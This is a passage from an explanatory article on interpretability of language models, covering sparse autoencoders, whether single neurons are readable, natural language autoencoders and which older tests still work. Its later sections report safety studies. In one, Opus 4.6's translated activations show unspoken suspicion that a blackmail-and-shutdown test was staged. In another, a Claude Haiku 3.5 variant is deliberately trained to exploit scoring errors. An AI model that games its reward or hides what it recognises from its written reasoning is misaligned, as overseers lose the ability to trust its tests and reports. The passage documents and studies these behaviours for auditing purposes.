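where *b* is a constant, *d*ᵢ is a fixed pattern of activity belonging to unit *i*, and *a*ᵢ is how strongly that unit is active. In the classic version, training minimises

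$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term penalises a poor approximation and the second penalises activity in the units, so most of them stay at zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a unit most and give it a name, such as "chest pain".

This explanation can go wrong in two ways. It describes the approximation *ĥ*, so it misses anything in *h* that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. A unit's name is also a guess based on a sample of texts, so a unit called "chest pain" might respond to any mention of a chest.

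The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) found that better scores on the measures researchers usually optimise did not reliably make sparse autoencoders more useful in practice. *AxBench* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two tasks. Telling the model what to do worked better for changing its behaviour, and using the difference between average activations for texts with and without a concept worked better for detecting that concept.

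Researchers have also applied the randomisation test to sparse autoencoders by training them on language models with random weights. Some features of trained models clearly reflected something the model had learned, but the common summary scores often could not show whether a given autoencoder had found such features. A good score therefore needs a comparison with a random network, just as a saliency map does.

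*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems and measuring whether its methods help.

### Whether single neurons are readable after all

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons, the individual units of a network, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example, a neuron in the image network Inception v1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If this were right, separating the concepts would require a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder.

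Nick Cammarata, who helped find some of the original evidence, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so the neuron looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't followed its development.

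Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump. Someone could fairly describe that as one job or several. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough guide.

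*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automatic description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

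In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. Because the 1% is a share of cases rather than neurons, it supports Cammarata's general claim but doesn't confirm the 90% figure.

Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's contribution with the J-lens, which averages gradients over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions have very noisy gradients that spoil the average, and offer a version that filters them out. Besides using the lens, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers.

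The most detailed tests come from Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran a kind of deletion test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and checked the descriptions in three ways:

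| Test of a neuron's description | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage, compared with random text | 95% correct |
| Replace its strong activations with ones predicted from the description | repairs 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off |
| Write new text to make it fire | fires more strongly than on anything in 10 billion tokens |

The second test is the most demanding, because a description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token. A description can pass the first test even if it is too broad. If a neuron fires only for rivers in Colorado, the description "Colorado" would still distinguish the passages where it fires from random text nearly every time.

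Even if a model needs only a small share of its neurons, that may still be too many for anyone to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the deletion test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Goodfire figure of 7.8% of active neurons also leaves out a group that is active for every token. With that group included, the same rule keeps about 18%.

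This may be why reactions to Cammarata's essay differ so much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Researchers could have a good label for almost every neuron and still not know how 286,000 of them combined to put one patient ahead of another.

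For some purposes, though, a few neurons are enough. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. A hospital should therefore probably train a classifier if it has plenty of labelled examples, but could try neurons if it has none.

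### Translating internal activity into text

The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produces explanations that people can read directly. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, and report the result as

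$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average activation. FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is 0 if the tool always outputs the average and 1 if it rebuilds every activation exactly. The finished tools reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions leave out 20% to 40% of the variance.

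A high score doesn't guarantee a truthful description, because the two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements about general themes were true more often than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more often true. A reader can check statements about the input against the text, but can't check statements about the model's internal reasoning that way.

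To check those statements, the researchers changed a description and measured the effect on the model. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, rebuilt the activation from the edited description and shifted the model's activity in the direction of the change. About half the time, the model then wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house".

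They did the same with the odd-number request by changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than when they pushed its activity in a random direction. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit didn't contain the answer it produced.

The tool can also reveal information that the written reasoning omits. In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down has a secret it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion that the situation was a test. But the translated activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

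Nobody knows the right answer here, so the researchers checked whether such signs were more common where they should be. The signs were more frequent in tests than in real use, and tended to become less common when the researchers made test questions more realistic. They appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the written output never mentioned being tested. But on the blackmail test, the tool found fewer signs than appeared in the written reasoning, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

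Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tests the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 deliberately trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to find the common cause of this odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with the tool and under 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the underlying motive.

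The agent with the new tool still failed at least 85% of the time, so a failed search is only weak evidence that there is nothing to find. The result also depended on which layer the tool read. At a later layer, the tool revealed specific habits but not the motive. When agents could search the part of the training data that described the scoring errors, a simple search did well and the tool added nothing.

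Another approach is to ask about an activation directly. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, such as what language a text is in. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar tools and found that rewording a question could shift the tools' scores by about 10% in either direction. A question can also suggest an answer. A tool asked whether the model treated a patient as elderly may guess "yes", so an unprompted description that mentions old age is better evidence.

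The autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, which limits how much anyone can check. At 300 tokens per description, covering every token of a 5,000-token conversation would take 1.5 million tokens, so testers usually have to check a sample.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey explains that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it needs to investigate real cases of misbehaviour and expects models' written reasoning to become less informative. Complete explanations have also proved difficult, while work on translating networks' internal activity into text is progressing. Anthropic already uses monitors based on interpretability tools, but the team doesn't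 yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

### Which older tests still work

Tests that change something and measure the effect carry over best. Others depend on having a fixed list of input features, which a language model lacks:

| Older test | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Planting a known answer | Yes, but only for influences that someone thought to plant |
| Deletion | Yes, for neurons, features or steps of reasoning; deleting words can leave text unlike anything the model normally reads |
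| Random weights | Yes, for features; a random model writes nonsense, so its chain of thought tells testers nothing |
| Small changes to the input | Partly; deleting "no" from "no chest pain" is a tiny edit that should change the explanation |
| Comparing methods | Yes, if the methods don't share the same weakness |
| Removing features and retraining | Hardly ever; training a large model again for each test costs far too much |
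| Shapley values | With difficulty; there is no average patient note to use as a baseline |
| Studies with users | Yes, but an AI agent did the auditing test above, so it can't show whether people would benefit |

In the case of the rigged calculation tool, the text translation suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before it received the tool's result. The researchers then traced the answer with attribution graphs, which estimate how internal features affect a particular output, and found the same thing. They recommend using text translation to form hypotheses and slower methods to test them.

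### Explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability

Researchers who study the inside of language models mostly call their field mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes its aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind what neural networks can do. Moshkovitz and colleagues count it as a branch of explainable AI, along with sparse autoencoders and chains of thought. Of the papers they sampled, 31% were about concept-based explanations (including sparse autoencoders), 19% were about mechanistic interpretability and 18% were about feature attribution, though these categories overlap.

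The two groups use some of the same words differently:

| Word | In explainable AI | In mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | people can follow the model's decision rule because of how it was built | people can find out what a part of a trained network does |
| Feature | an input, such as age | a pattern in the network's internal activity |

A supplier could truthfully tell the hospital that its language model has "interpretable neurons" under the second definition, even though the model is still a black box under the first. Weight-sparse transformers come closer to satisfying both definitions because their developers train them to have fewer connections for people to follow. For any other language model, the hospital should ask which neurons the supplier has examined and whether switching them off changes the recommendations.
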